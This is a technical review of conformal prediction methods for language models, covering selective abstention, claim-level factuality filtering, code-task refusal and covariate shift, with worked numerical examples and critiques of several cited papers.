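| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
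| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | none answered |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Log-probability | 14.3% | 37.1% | 22.7% |

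On Temporal Sequences, agreement left far fewer questions unanswered than log-probability did, as one would expect with long answers. On TriviaQA, agreement did better than log-probability at the 20% target and worse at the 10% target.

With the match count, the model abstained on every TriviaQA question at the 10% target because even full agreement was not reliable enough. The strictest threshold, short of abstaining on every question, accepts an answer only if all ten other samples match it. That threshold failed on the 800 calibration questions, so at least 80 of them must have had a wrong answer that all ten samples matched.

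With the expected match count, the system still answered some questions, because fractional scores can separate questions that all have ten matches. But the answers it gave were no more accurate. When the target fell from 20% to 10%, the joint error halved because the system answered 35% of the questions instead of 89%, while the selective error rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. With only 200 test questions, that rise could be due to chance.

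The joint errors on TriviaQA are also lower than in calibration. At the 20% target, the error for the expected match count was 19.7% in calibration and 14.2% on the test questions, so those questions were probably somewhat easier.

These figures depend on the correctness test. For TriviaQA, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the words in the reference. They checked 100 answers by hand and found no mistakes. For Temporal Sequences, they had Gemini Pro itself compare the answer with the reference, and chose a cut-off that made four mistakes in 100. By their calculation, the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one, so a 5% target guarantees a true joint error of at most about 10%. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) sketches an extension that would set two thresholds for this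 method at once, using a single calibration set.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried several bounds meant to hold for 95% of calibration sets instead of on average, and reported that the better ones caused almost no extra abstentions. Their results for small calibration sets can't be right. With ten calibration questions and a target error rate of 10%, the model answered over 99% of the Temporal Sequences questions under one of these bounds. But a system with a true error rate of 25% would make no mistakes on ten questions 5.6% of the time, so ten questions can never establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

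### Bounding the selective error

The proof does not work for the selective error, which is the loss divided by the share of questions answered. Its third step fails because raising the threshold can increase the selective error. In the 99-question example, the selective error falls from 12.9% to 8.0% as the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, then rises to 10.0% at full agreement. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method by Geifman and El-Yaniv, which searches for a threshold as if the selective error always fell as the threshold rose.

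Learn then Test, the framework behind Conformal Language Modeling, doesn't need the error to fall steadily, because it tests each threshold separately. To bound the selective error, the user counts only the answered calibration questions. If a threshold answers r of them and gets w wrong, the p-value for the hypothesis that its selective error exceeds α is

P(Binomial(r, α) ≤ w)

At a threshold of 0.9, the system answers r = 50 questions and gets w = 4 wrong, so with α = 0.10 the p-value is 0.43. The observed selective error of 8% is below the target, but 50 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. To pass at the 5% level, the system could get at most one of 50 answers wrong, or 12 of 200. The correction for multiple tests and the need for independent draws also apply here.

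Conformal selection offers a bound that holds on average and needs only exchangeability. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) apply it to generated text in *Conformal Alignment*. They train a predictor to estimate whether an output is good enough, using signals that can include agreement, and then decide on a whole batch of new questions together. Each new question gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with at least the same confidence) / (n + 1)

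A small p-value means that few wrong answers had such high confidence. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses, sorts the m p-values in the batch and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. The system answers the k questions with the smallest p-values and abstains on the rest. The expected share of wrong answers among those given is then at most α, counting the share as zero if the system answers no questions in the batch.

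The procedure works because p estimates the joint error at a given confidence level, and k/m is the share of the batch that the system would answer. Requiring p ≤ αk/m therefore keeps the estimated selective error at or below α.

In the 99-question example, a new question has a p-value of 0.04 if its agreement is 1.0, 0.05 if it is 0.9, and 0.10 if it is 0.7. Suppose 50 of 100 new questions have an agreement of at least 0.9 and 70 have at least 0.7. With α = 0.10, the system can answer the 50, because 0.05 ≤ 0.10 × 50/100. It can't answer all 70, because 0.10 > 0.10 × 70/100 = 0.07. With conformal risk control, the system would have answered all 70.

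The advantage depends on having a batch. For a single new question, m is 1 and the condition becomes p ≤ α, which is the conformal abstention rule. The expected share of wrong answers then equals the probability that the system answers and is wrong, so the guarantee bounds only this joint probability.

### Adaptive conformal semantic entropy

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) claim in the abstract of *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* to bound the selective error, which is the error rate among accepted answers, but their theorem bounds a different quantity.

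The method draws ten answers at a temperature of 0.3, turns them into vectors and clusters them. Each answer belongs partly to every cluster, in proportion to its similarity to the cluster's centre. The basic score is the entropy of the average cluster weights, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. The method then raises the score if the clusters look fragile, for example if the largest one is small or its answers are far apart.

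To set the threshold, Karimi and colleagues take the calibration questions that the model answered correctly and use the (1 − α) quantile of their scores. They prove that

P(system answers | its answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

This limits how many correct answers the system withholds, but not how many wrong answers it gives. If the score were random noise, the system would answer at least 90% of the questions at α = 0.10, and its selective error would equal the model's ordinary error rate. In the 99-question example, the most frequent answer is correct on 74 questions, and accepting only answers with agreement of 0.7 or more keeps 61 of those. To keep 90% of the correct answers, the threshold would have to drop below 0.7, into a group where 16 of 29 answers are wrong.

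The reported selective errors are nevertheless close to the claim, at 4.4%, 8.8% and 17.8% for α of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. At α = 0.10 the method answered 75.8% of the questions, compared with 52.1% for ordinary semantic entropy, which had a selective error of 11.8%. However, the stated rule can't have produced these results. Under that rule, a smaller α raises the limit on uncertainty, so the system should answer more questions. In the results it answered fewer, 55.4% at α = 0.05 compared with 89.4% at α = 0.20. The experiments may have used a threshold chosen to control the selective error directly, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

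Karimi and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine of ten samples and Canberra in one. They give a basic score of 0.55, just under the threshold of 0.58, and the adjustment raises it to 0.62, so the system abstains. But the printed formula gives a much higher basic score. If the vectors for the two answers are unrelated, with a cosine of 0, the cluster weights are 0.63 and 0.37 and the basic score is 0.95. An even split gives 1, so with two clusters the score barely differs between strong agreement and none.

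If all ten answers are identical, they form one cluster and the score is 0. The adjustment multiplies the odds of uncertainty, which are also 0, so it can't raise the score. If all ten samples named Sydney, the system would always answer.

The score separated right from wrong answers well in the experiments. With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

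### Geometry-calibrated abstention

Xu and colleagues let the user choose α, the share of questions to leave unanswered, instead of an error rate. The threshold is the usual conformal quantile of the uncertainty scores for all calibration questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly. The system then answers a new question with probability at least 1 − α, but this guarantee does not limit how often those answers are wrong.

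A second guarantee does concern correctness, and it addresses the selective error:

P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

where c is the number of calibration questions answered correctly and 1 − β is roughly the share of those that pass the threshold. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the chance that a correct answer passes by the chance that an answer is correct, and divides by the chance of answering.

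The weak point is that Xu and colleagues treat c/n, the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, as its true accuracy. Suppose the model answers 74 of 99 calibration questions correctly, and the threshold passes 50 answers, 46 of them correct. The bound is then 89.9%, only about two percentage points below the 92% observed accuracy of those 50. If the true accuracy of passed answers were 89%, at least 46 of 50 would still be correct about a third of the time, and the bound would be too high. The formula is close to an ordinary estimate of selective accuracy, whereas Learn then Test would include a margin for chance.

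The uncertainty score is based on the token probabilities of a single answer, not on agreement between answers, and adjusts those probabilities with signals from the model's layers. Each layer contains a block that Xu and colleagues describe as storing much of the model's factual knowledge. They measure how much this block contributes to the model's internal vector, how far the vector turns from step to step, and how close its direction is to that of questions the model answered correctly. A small trained model combines the signals.

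Xu and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets and reported an average selective accuracy of 75.0%. The table compares the AUROC of their score with that of semantic entropy for Google's Gemma-3-4B.

| Dataset | Geometry-calibrated score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Simple Questions | 0.82 | 0.73 |
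| SciQ | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The comparison favours the geometry-calibrated score because that score was fitted to labelled questions. Xu and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to fit it, while semantic entropy needs no labels. They also trained calibrators for the competing methods. This rarely helped, but a calibrator can learn little from the single number each method produces.

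On TruthfulQA, agreement had an AUROC of 0.44 for predicting correctness, which is below chance. The model's samples tended to agree slightly more when it was wrong, so a rule that answers when agreement is high would do worse than one that abstains at random. A likely cause is that the model repeats the misconceptions these questions tend to elicit.

### Abstaining from programming tasks

Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so comparing their text is a poor way to tell whether they agree. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, compare what the programs do. Their method, CodeRefuser, has the model write 64 programs and 64 test cases for a task, then runs every program on every test. Programs with identical outputs on all the tests form an answer group. CodeRefuser attempts the task if the largest group contains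 a large enough share of the programs or, in a second version, if the entropy over the groups is low enough.

Some of the generated tests are invalid. For example, if the task is to compute the n-th Fibonacci number, one correct program might raise an error for a negative n, another might return 0 and a third might never finish. The three would be in different groups even though they all solve the task. CodeRefuser therefore drops tests on which many programs crash or the outputs vary widely. However, dropping tests because the outputs differ could also hide real disagreement between the programs.

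Zhou and colleagues define a task's risk as the probability that k randomly chosen programs are all wrong. If c of n programs are correct, the estimate is

H@k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the experiments, k was 3 and the tolerance α was 0.20. A task then counts as within the model's ability if at least 27 of 64 programs are correct, or about 42%. The method doesn't certify any particular program, and a user who runs only one could get a wrong one more than half the time on an acceptable task.

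For calibration, Zhou and colleagues judge correctness with the benchmark's own tests. They use Learn then Test to choose thresholds for which, with 90% confidence, the average of H@3 over all tasks is at most 0.20, counting refused tasks as 0. This guarantee concerns correctness, but it covers answered and refused tasks together. If CodeRefuser refused half the tasks, the average H@3 among the rest could be as high as 0.40. Learn then Test can also bound the average among answered tasks, if the user tests that instead.

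Zhou and colleagues also claim that each new task's own risk is at most 0.20 with 90% probability. This doesn't follow, because if CodeRefuser accepted every task and the model always failed on 20% of them and never failed on the rest, the average risk would be exactly 0.20, but only 80% of tasks would be within the limit. In their experiments on HumanEval, more than 90% of tasks did stay within it.

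The experiments used four open code models on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of nearly 1,000 short Python problems. The main measure was precision, the share of refused tasks that the model was likely to fail. With the largest-group rule on HumanEval, precision was 72.0% for DeepSeek-Coder and 73.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 49.3% and 24.3% for the best competing methods. Without test filtering, precision for Qwen2.5-Coder was only 44.4%.

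Zhou and colleagues left out recall, the share of hopeless tasks that the system refuses, because refusing everything would maximise it. Recall can still be calculated from the reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an F1 score of 53.9% implies a recall of about 43%, so CodeRefuser attempted more than half of the tasks it should have refused. For DeepSeek-Coder, recall was about 68%. Some of these failures to refuse may occur because programs that share a bug produce the same outputs and form one large group.

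On MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder had to refuse about 30% of the tasks to stay within the tolerance, compared with over 80% when it used a score based on token probabilities.

### Calibrating without reference answers

The methods so far all need reference answers or tests. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) computes its basic threshold from sampled answers alone. It turns each answer into a vector and scores how atypical the answer is compared with the others. The calibration answers and a new answer are exchangeable if the model generates them in the same way, so the usual conformal argument gives

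P(a new sampled answer is within the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee concerns whether an answer is typical of the model's samples. Calibration never compares an answer with the truth, so the bound can't limit the joint or the selective error. For example, suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 90% of the time and Canberra 10% of the time. A filter that keeps Sydney and removes Canberra satisfies the guarantee at α = 0.10 because it accepts 90% of new samples, even though every answer it accepts is wrong.

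In an additional alignment step, the user states a condition for a batch of answers, such as higher factual accuracy after filtering. The step then calibrates the filter's strictness so that the condition holds for a new batch with probability at least 1 − α. If the condition concerns facts, checking it on the calibration batches again requires reference answers or another way to judge correctness. The guarantee also covers only the stated condition. If filtering raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 30%, accuracy has improved, but 70% of the remaining answers are wrong.

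### The reliability level

Mouzouni's reliability level is the number of correct majority answers on the calibration questions divided by n + 1, and it describes a system that never abstains. Plain accuracy is the same number divided by n. GPT-4.1's level of 94.6% on GSM8K corresponds to 474 correct answers out of 500, a plain accuracy of 94.8%.

The reliability level is 100% minus the smallest α at which conformal abstention allows the system to answer every question. With 26 wrong answers on the calibration questions, the rule requires (26 + 1)/501 ≤ α, so α must be at least 5.4%. At a target of 5%, the rule would allow only 24 wrong answers, so the threshold would have to withhold at least two of the 26.

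The reliability level adds little to plain accuracy as a measure of a model's performance. The two differ by 0.2 percentage points with 500 questions and by at most two points with 50, and neither shows which questions the model gets wrong. A confidence interval is more informative. For 474 correct answers out of 500, the 95% interval runs from about 92.5% to 96.4%, which is about 20 times as wide as the 0.2-point difference.

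## Checking the separate claims in a long answer

A system that must either give an answer or abstain will discard a whole biography because of one wrong date. Deleting only the date would preserve the rest, but agreement between whole answers can't show which part is wrong, because long answers rarely match. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, and each has a 90% chance of appearing in another sampled biography. If these chances are independent, the other biography contains all ten only 35% of the time, or all 20 only 12% of the time if there are 20 claims. The samples also differ in which facts they mention, so a rule that groups two answers only when each entails the other puts almost all K samples in groups of their own. Each of those answers then has a frequency of 1/K, so agreement can't show which one to trust.

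Two biographies that differ as a whole can still agree on most individual facts. A system can therefore measure agreement on each claim by counting how many other sampled answers support it.

### Conformal factuality

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use these counts to decide which claims to delete. Their method, conformal factuality, calibrates the threshold in five steps.

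1. Generate an answer to each calibration question and split it into claims, short statements that someone can check separately.
2. Sample further answers to the same question and count how many of them support each claim. This count is the claim's score.
3. Label each claim in the original answer as true or false.
4. Find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from the answer. If a claim has to score above the threshold to survive, this is the highest score of any false claim. It serves as the answer's nonconformity score. An answer with no false claims gets −∞, because nothing has to be removed.
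5. Sort the n nonconformity scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.

For a new question, the system splits and scores the answer in the same way, deletes every claim at or below the threshold, and has a language model merge the rest into readable text. The guarantee is

P(every claim kept is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is the same as for prediction sets. By exchangeability, the highest score of any false claim in the new answer is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is, the system deletes all the false claims.

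The guarantee covers the answer as a whole, so a biography with nine true claims and one false one counts as a failure. This is much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. If each claim were true with probability 0.9, independently of the others, only about 35% of ten-claim answers would be entirely true.

Mohri and Hashimoto show that a filtered answer can be treated as a prediction set. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents the set of all more specific statements that imply it, including the full correct answer, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The short statement is true exactly when its set contains the correct answer. Deleting claims makes an answer less specific and its set larger.

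For short answers, there was no finite threshold when too many questions lacked a correct sample. Conformal factuality avoids this problem because an empty answer contains no false claims. Every calibration answer therefore has a threshold that removes all its false claims, so the method can meet any target α of at least 1/(n + 1), though it may have to delete every claim to do so.

### Five claims and five further samples

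Suppose a model writes a short biography of Marie Curie with five claims, and the user samples five more biographies.

| Claim | Samples that support it | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 5 | yes |
| She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry | 5 | yes |
| She discovered polonium | 4 | yes |
| She died in 1935 | 3 | no, in 1934 |
| She had two daughters | 1 | yes |

If this is a calibration question, its nonconformity score is 3, the support for the wrong year of death. Suppose the user has 99 calibration questions with the following scores.

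| Highest support for a false claim | Questions | Places in the sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| no false claim | 40 | 1 to 40 |
| 0 or 1 | 22 | 41 to 62 |
| 2 | 20 | 63 to 82 |
| 3 | 11 | 83 to 93 |
| 4 | 4 | 94 to 97 |
| 5 | 2 | 98 to 99 |

At α = 0.10, k is 90 and the threshold is 3, so the system keeps a claim only if at least four samples support it. If the Curie biography answers a new question, the system keeps the first three claims and deletes the other two. At α = 0.20, k is 80 and the threshold is 2. The system then keeps the wrong year, so the answer counts as a failure. At α = 0.02, the threshold is 5. No claim can have more than five supporting samples, so the system deletes every claim in every answer.

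The claim about the daughters is true, but the system deletes it because only one other biography mentioned them. Counting support treats a sample that doesn't mention a claim the same as one that contradicts it. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt instead gives a claim 1 point if a sample supports it, −1 if the sample contradicts it and 0 if the sample doesn't mention it. If the two remaining samples correctly said 1934, the wrong year would score 3 − 2 = 1. The daughters would also score 1, so the claims would tie instead of being two points apart.

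Mohri and Hashimoto's rule keeps a claim whose score equals the threshold, so it would keep a false claim with exactly that score. They prevent this by adding a little random noise to the scores. Requiring a score strictly above the threshold, as in the example, also works.

### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies from the FActScore benchmark, on Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google, which the model could answer at length) and on competition problems from MATH, where each solution step counts as a claim. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims, checked the claims against five more answers and merged the remaining claims.

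The researchers used 50 inputs per dataset. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. They counted unverifiable claims as false and subjective ones as true. The table gives approximate results for the frequency score, which is the number of samples that support a claim.

| Dataset | Entirely true answers before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
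|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% to 30% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Removing more steps on MATH raised the share of entirely true answers to 95%. On FActScore, at a target of 80%, the system removed about half of the claims from most biographies, rather than all of the claims from half of them and none from the rest.

To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset into halves 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of entirely true answers averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. With 25 questions in each half, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points at α = 0.10 and 11 points at α = 0.20.

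They compared the frequency score with GPT-4's stated confidence in each claim, the claim's position in the answer, random scores, and an ideal score based on the true labels. Frequency and stated confidence both gave a reasonable trade-off between truth and lost content, and they found frequency especially promising. But the frequency score used stated confidence to break ties, which are very common with five samples. The experiment therefore compares confidence alone with a combination of frequency and confidence. With 50 inputs, a share near 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so small differences between the scores could be due to chance.

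Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker requirement that lets an answer pass if a certain fraction of its claims are true: 70% for FActScore, 90% for Natural Questions and 80% for MATH. The system then removed only slightly fewer claims. Their printed formula for this version puts the accepted fraction where the error rate should be. With a fraction of 0.7, the formula as printed would set the threshold near the 30th percentile of the calibration scores, regardless of the target error rate.

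### A guarantee that varies with the question

A long answer is more likely than a short one to contain a false claim that is supported by chance, but a single threshold treats both the same. Suppose each false claim independently has a 5% chance of support from at least four of five samples. An answer with one false claim then has a 5% chance of containing a false claim with that much support, and an answer with ten has a 40% chance. A threshold that is right on average therefore deletes too much from some answers and too little from others.

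Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the question, such as its topic. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the nonconformity scores as a function of those features. For groups of questions that the user defines in advance, the guarantee becomes

P(every claim kept is true | the question belongs to group G) ≥ 1 − α

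If the groups don't overlap, this amounts to calibrating each one separately. The regression also handles overlapping groups, such as medical questions and questions with long answers.

Holding every group to the same error rate can leave the harder groups with almost no text. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the error rate vary by question. On separate data, they estimate a function α(x) that gives each question an error rate at which enough of its claims should remain, and then calibrate the filter to match. The answer to an easy question might have a stated 90% probability of being entirely true, while the answer to a hard one might have 65% but keep more text. If 60 answers are given at 90% and 40 at 65%, about 54 + 26 = 80 of the 100 should be entirely true. Readers have to take the stated probability into account, since more than a third of the answers given at 65% may contain a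 false claim.

The choice of error rate can be misused to keep more claims at the expense of factuality. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) set the adaptive error rate so that the filter kept as many claims as the paper's own method did at a fixed α of 0.10. On a set of biographies, this required higher error rates, and the share of entirely true answers fell. The number of claims kept should therefore be compared only at the same level of factuality, just as set sizes should be compared only at the same coverage.

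*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the filter in a simpler way. It estimates a scale for each prompt from the prompt's embedding, divides the prompt's scores by that scale, and applies one global threshold to the results. If two prompts have scales of 0.8 and 0.4 and the global threshold is 1.1, the thresholds on their original scores are 0.88 and 0.44. The method sets the global threshold using a separate part of the calibration data, so the average guarantee still holds. But a poor estimate of the scale can leave some kinds of prompt with more errors than others.

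### A score learned from several signals

Cherian and colleagues also improve the score by combining four signals for each claim: how many other samples support it, the log-probability of its text, the model's own rating of whether it is true, and its position in the answer.

The conformal threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each answer, so a few bad cases can make it very strict. In the example with 99 questions, six answers contained a false claim supported by four or five samples. These six raised the threshold to 4 at α = 0.05, which deletes every claim without unanimous support. A score that ranked just those false claims lower would save far more text than one that improved the ordering of claims with little support. An ordinary classifier would instead learn to separate true claims from false ones on average, so Cherian and colleagues train the weights to maximize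 the number of claims kept after calibration. They calculate how a small change in each weight would move the threshold and adjust the weights accordingly. They don't report the learned weights, so the contribution of agreement to the combined score is unknown.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference* uses several models instead of one to score the claims. The models' scores often differed on which claims were false, so each model could help correct some of the others' mistakes. Using a plain average of the scores resulted in fewer accepted false claims than using a single model, and an optimised combination reduced the number further.

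### Answers with little or nothing left

An empty answer can't contain a false claim, so it satisfies the guarantee. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, the system removed every claim from a biography of a Colombian high jumper and returned only a statement that it was uncertain and a suggestion to use a search engine.

As in conformal abstention, the guarantee therefore bounds the joint error, which is the probability that an answer is non-empty and contains a false claim. If α = 0.10 and 40% of answers are empty, up to one in six of the non-empty answers may contain a false claim.

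One reply is to report how often the system returns any claims and how often those answers are entirely true. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) does this for agents that search for their own evidence. In its experiments, as the target became stricter, fewer answers had any claims left, but a higher share of the remaining answers were fully supported. The guarantee does not cover this improvement. A stricter threshold can also make the remaining answers worse, as the selective error showed.

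The share of claims kept is another common measure, but it treats all claims as equally useful. A system could raise it by filling answers with safe statements, such as that Marie Curie was a scientist. Deleting claims can also mislead readers. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes, and its answer listed four people with that name and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a reader wouldn't know that the name was ambiguous.

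### Claims that depend on one another

Conformal factuality checks each claim separately, and deleting one can make another hard to understand. In Mohri and Hashimoto's example of a para-athlete's biography, the filter removed the sentence about his childhood illness but kept a later one about him pursuing sport "despite his condition", which left the condition unexplained.

The problem is worse in mathematics, where each step relies on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to find two unknown coordinates, p and q, of points on a straight line. The model writes the slope in two ways, as −3/2 and as −9/(p − 2), sets them equal and correctly finds p = 8. It then makes a mistake with q. The ordinary filter removes the wrong steps at the end, but it also removes the line that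 introduces −9/(p − 2). The remaining steps are all true, but the next line sets −9/(p − 2) equal to −3/2 without showing where the expression came from.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, which means that each claim in an ordered list can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. In their method, GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. The filter can keep a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on, and conformal calibration chooses among the sets of claims that satisfy this rule. If the filter removes a false claim, it must also remove every claim derived from it, even a true one.

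They tested the method on problems from MATH and FELM, a benchmark for factual errors. At 90% coherent factuality, it kept about 80% of the claims. Calibration that ignored the graph missed its targets under the stricter definition. The coherence requirement removed less text than one might expect, because the filter sometimes used the graph to keep a necessary step that the ordinary filter would have deleted.

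GPT-4o can draw a wrong graph, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues can't verify that every graph meets the conditions of their theory, though they report that the graphs were good enough in practice. Coherent factuality also doesn't require a complete solution. An argument stays coherent if its end is cut off, so a filtered answer may stop before the result. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, and it wrongly evaluated i⁻²⁵ as i. The filter removed that step, so the answer ended at i + i⁻²⁵ + i and the user had to work out the remaining term. For someone who can finish the calculation, a partial answer is more helpful than a wrong one.

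### Errors in splitting, checking and merging

Conformal factuality uses a checker both to score claims and to label the calibration claims as true or false. To score a claim, the checker compares it with other sampled answers. Mistakes in this comparison make the scores worse, so the system deletes more than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Labeling mistakes matter more because they change what the guarantee means, just as errors in the correctness test do for short answers.

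Labelling errors also build up over a long answer. Suppose 2% of the claims that a checker accepts as true are false. If the errors are independent, an answer with ten accepted claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, nearly twice the entire error allowance at α = 0.10. Mohri and Hashimoto reduced this risk by labelling claims by hand, but this limited their study to 150 answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to split answers, merge claims and label their factuality. This makes much larger experiments practical, but the guarantee then covers claims that gpt-5-nano labels as true.

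Splitting an answer into smaller claims can preserve more correct information, but it gives the system more claims to check and label. For example, if one claim contains both a person's date and place of birth and the date is wrong, the system removes the correct place too.

The last step, merging the surviving claims into one text, can introduce errors after filtering. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that merging neither adds nor removes information, but a language model writes the merged text and may do either. They suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that a user can compare the two.

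### Repeated false claims and retrieved documents

Some false claims pass the filter because the model makes them in every sample. In the example with 99 questions, two answers contained a false claim that all five further samples supported. The filter could remove such a claim only by deleting every claim, as it did at α = 0.02.

Documents can provide evidence beyond the model's own samples. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system searches a collection of texts and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. The scorer in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* can use the retrieved text when it rates a claim. If all the samples repeat a wrong date but the text has the right one, the scorer can still give the claim a low score.

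*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to questions that need several rounds of search, in which the system rewrites its query using what it has already found. The goal is for the retrieved evidence to support every claim in the final answer. Whether a claim is supported can differ from whether it is true, because the documents can be wrong or the search can miss the one that supports a true claim.

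The filter can't repair a poor search, because it starts only after the answer is complete. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* makes this point about agents that decide for themselves what to look up next. The agent's searches are part of the random procedure that must stay the same between calibration and use, because they affect both the claims it makes and the evidence available for scoring them. If the operator adds documents to the collection or gives the agent more searches, the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold, even if the new answers are better.

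## Changed conditions and uneven coverage across questions

Adding documents to an agent's collection can change the model's answers to the same questions, while a new group of users brings different questions to the same model. Both changes can break exchangeability, but they need different repairs. Even if nothing changes, 90% coverage is an average across questions, so coverage on some topics can be far lower.

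### New topics and harder questions

Angelopoulos and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of questions that does not change the distribution of answers to each question. For agreement scores, this also requires the model to answer each question as it did during calibration.

Suppose a user calibrates on 160 easy and 40 hard questions, using the rank of the correct answer as the score.

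| Rank of the correct answer | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |

At α = 0.10, k is 181 and the threshold is 2, so the sets cover all the easy questions and 75% of the hard ones. If 60% of the new questions are hard, coverage falls to 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 75% = 85%.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), corrects for the new mix. It gives each calibration question a weight w(xᵢ), the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that question under the new conditions divided by its probability during calibration. The threshold is the smallest t for which

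Σ w(xᵢ) 1(sᵢ ≤ t) / (Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where x is the new question. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

In the example, easy questions have a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and hard ones have a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3, so the calibration weights add up to 200. Questions with a rank of 1 or 2 account for 170 of that, or about 85%, so the threshold rises to 3. If all the new questions were easy, the weights would be 1.25 for easy questions and 0 for hard ones, and the threshold would fall to 1. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe the threshold rising when questions become harder and falling when they become easier.

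Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. Its effective size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 40,000/400 = 100 in the first case, half the actual number of questions. Weighting also can't help with a topic that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no scores to weight. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, calls the method the standard tool for this problem. The method's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a user who wants it to hold for most individual sets has to choose a stricter level.

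The correction is exact only if the user knows the likelihood ratio, and nobody knows the probability of every possible prompt. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate the ratio. They turn each question into a vector of 384 numbers and train a classifier to distinguish the calibration questions from a batch of new ones. Calibration questions that the classifier scores as more similar to the new ones get larger weights. This requires a batch of new questions but not their answers.

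The weighted formula assigns the new question's weight, w(x), to an infinite score. An unfamiliar question can have such a large weight that its set must include every possible answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace w(x) with the largest weight of any calibration question. With an effective size of 100, the infinite score still receives between 1% and 9% of the total weight. At α = 0.10, a 9% share would use almost all of the error allowance, so very uneven weights enlarge the sets.

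Lin and colleagues tested the method with 16 open models on MMLU, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The score was one minus the answer's token probability. With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models had median coverage below the target. Weighting raised median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger.

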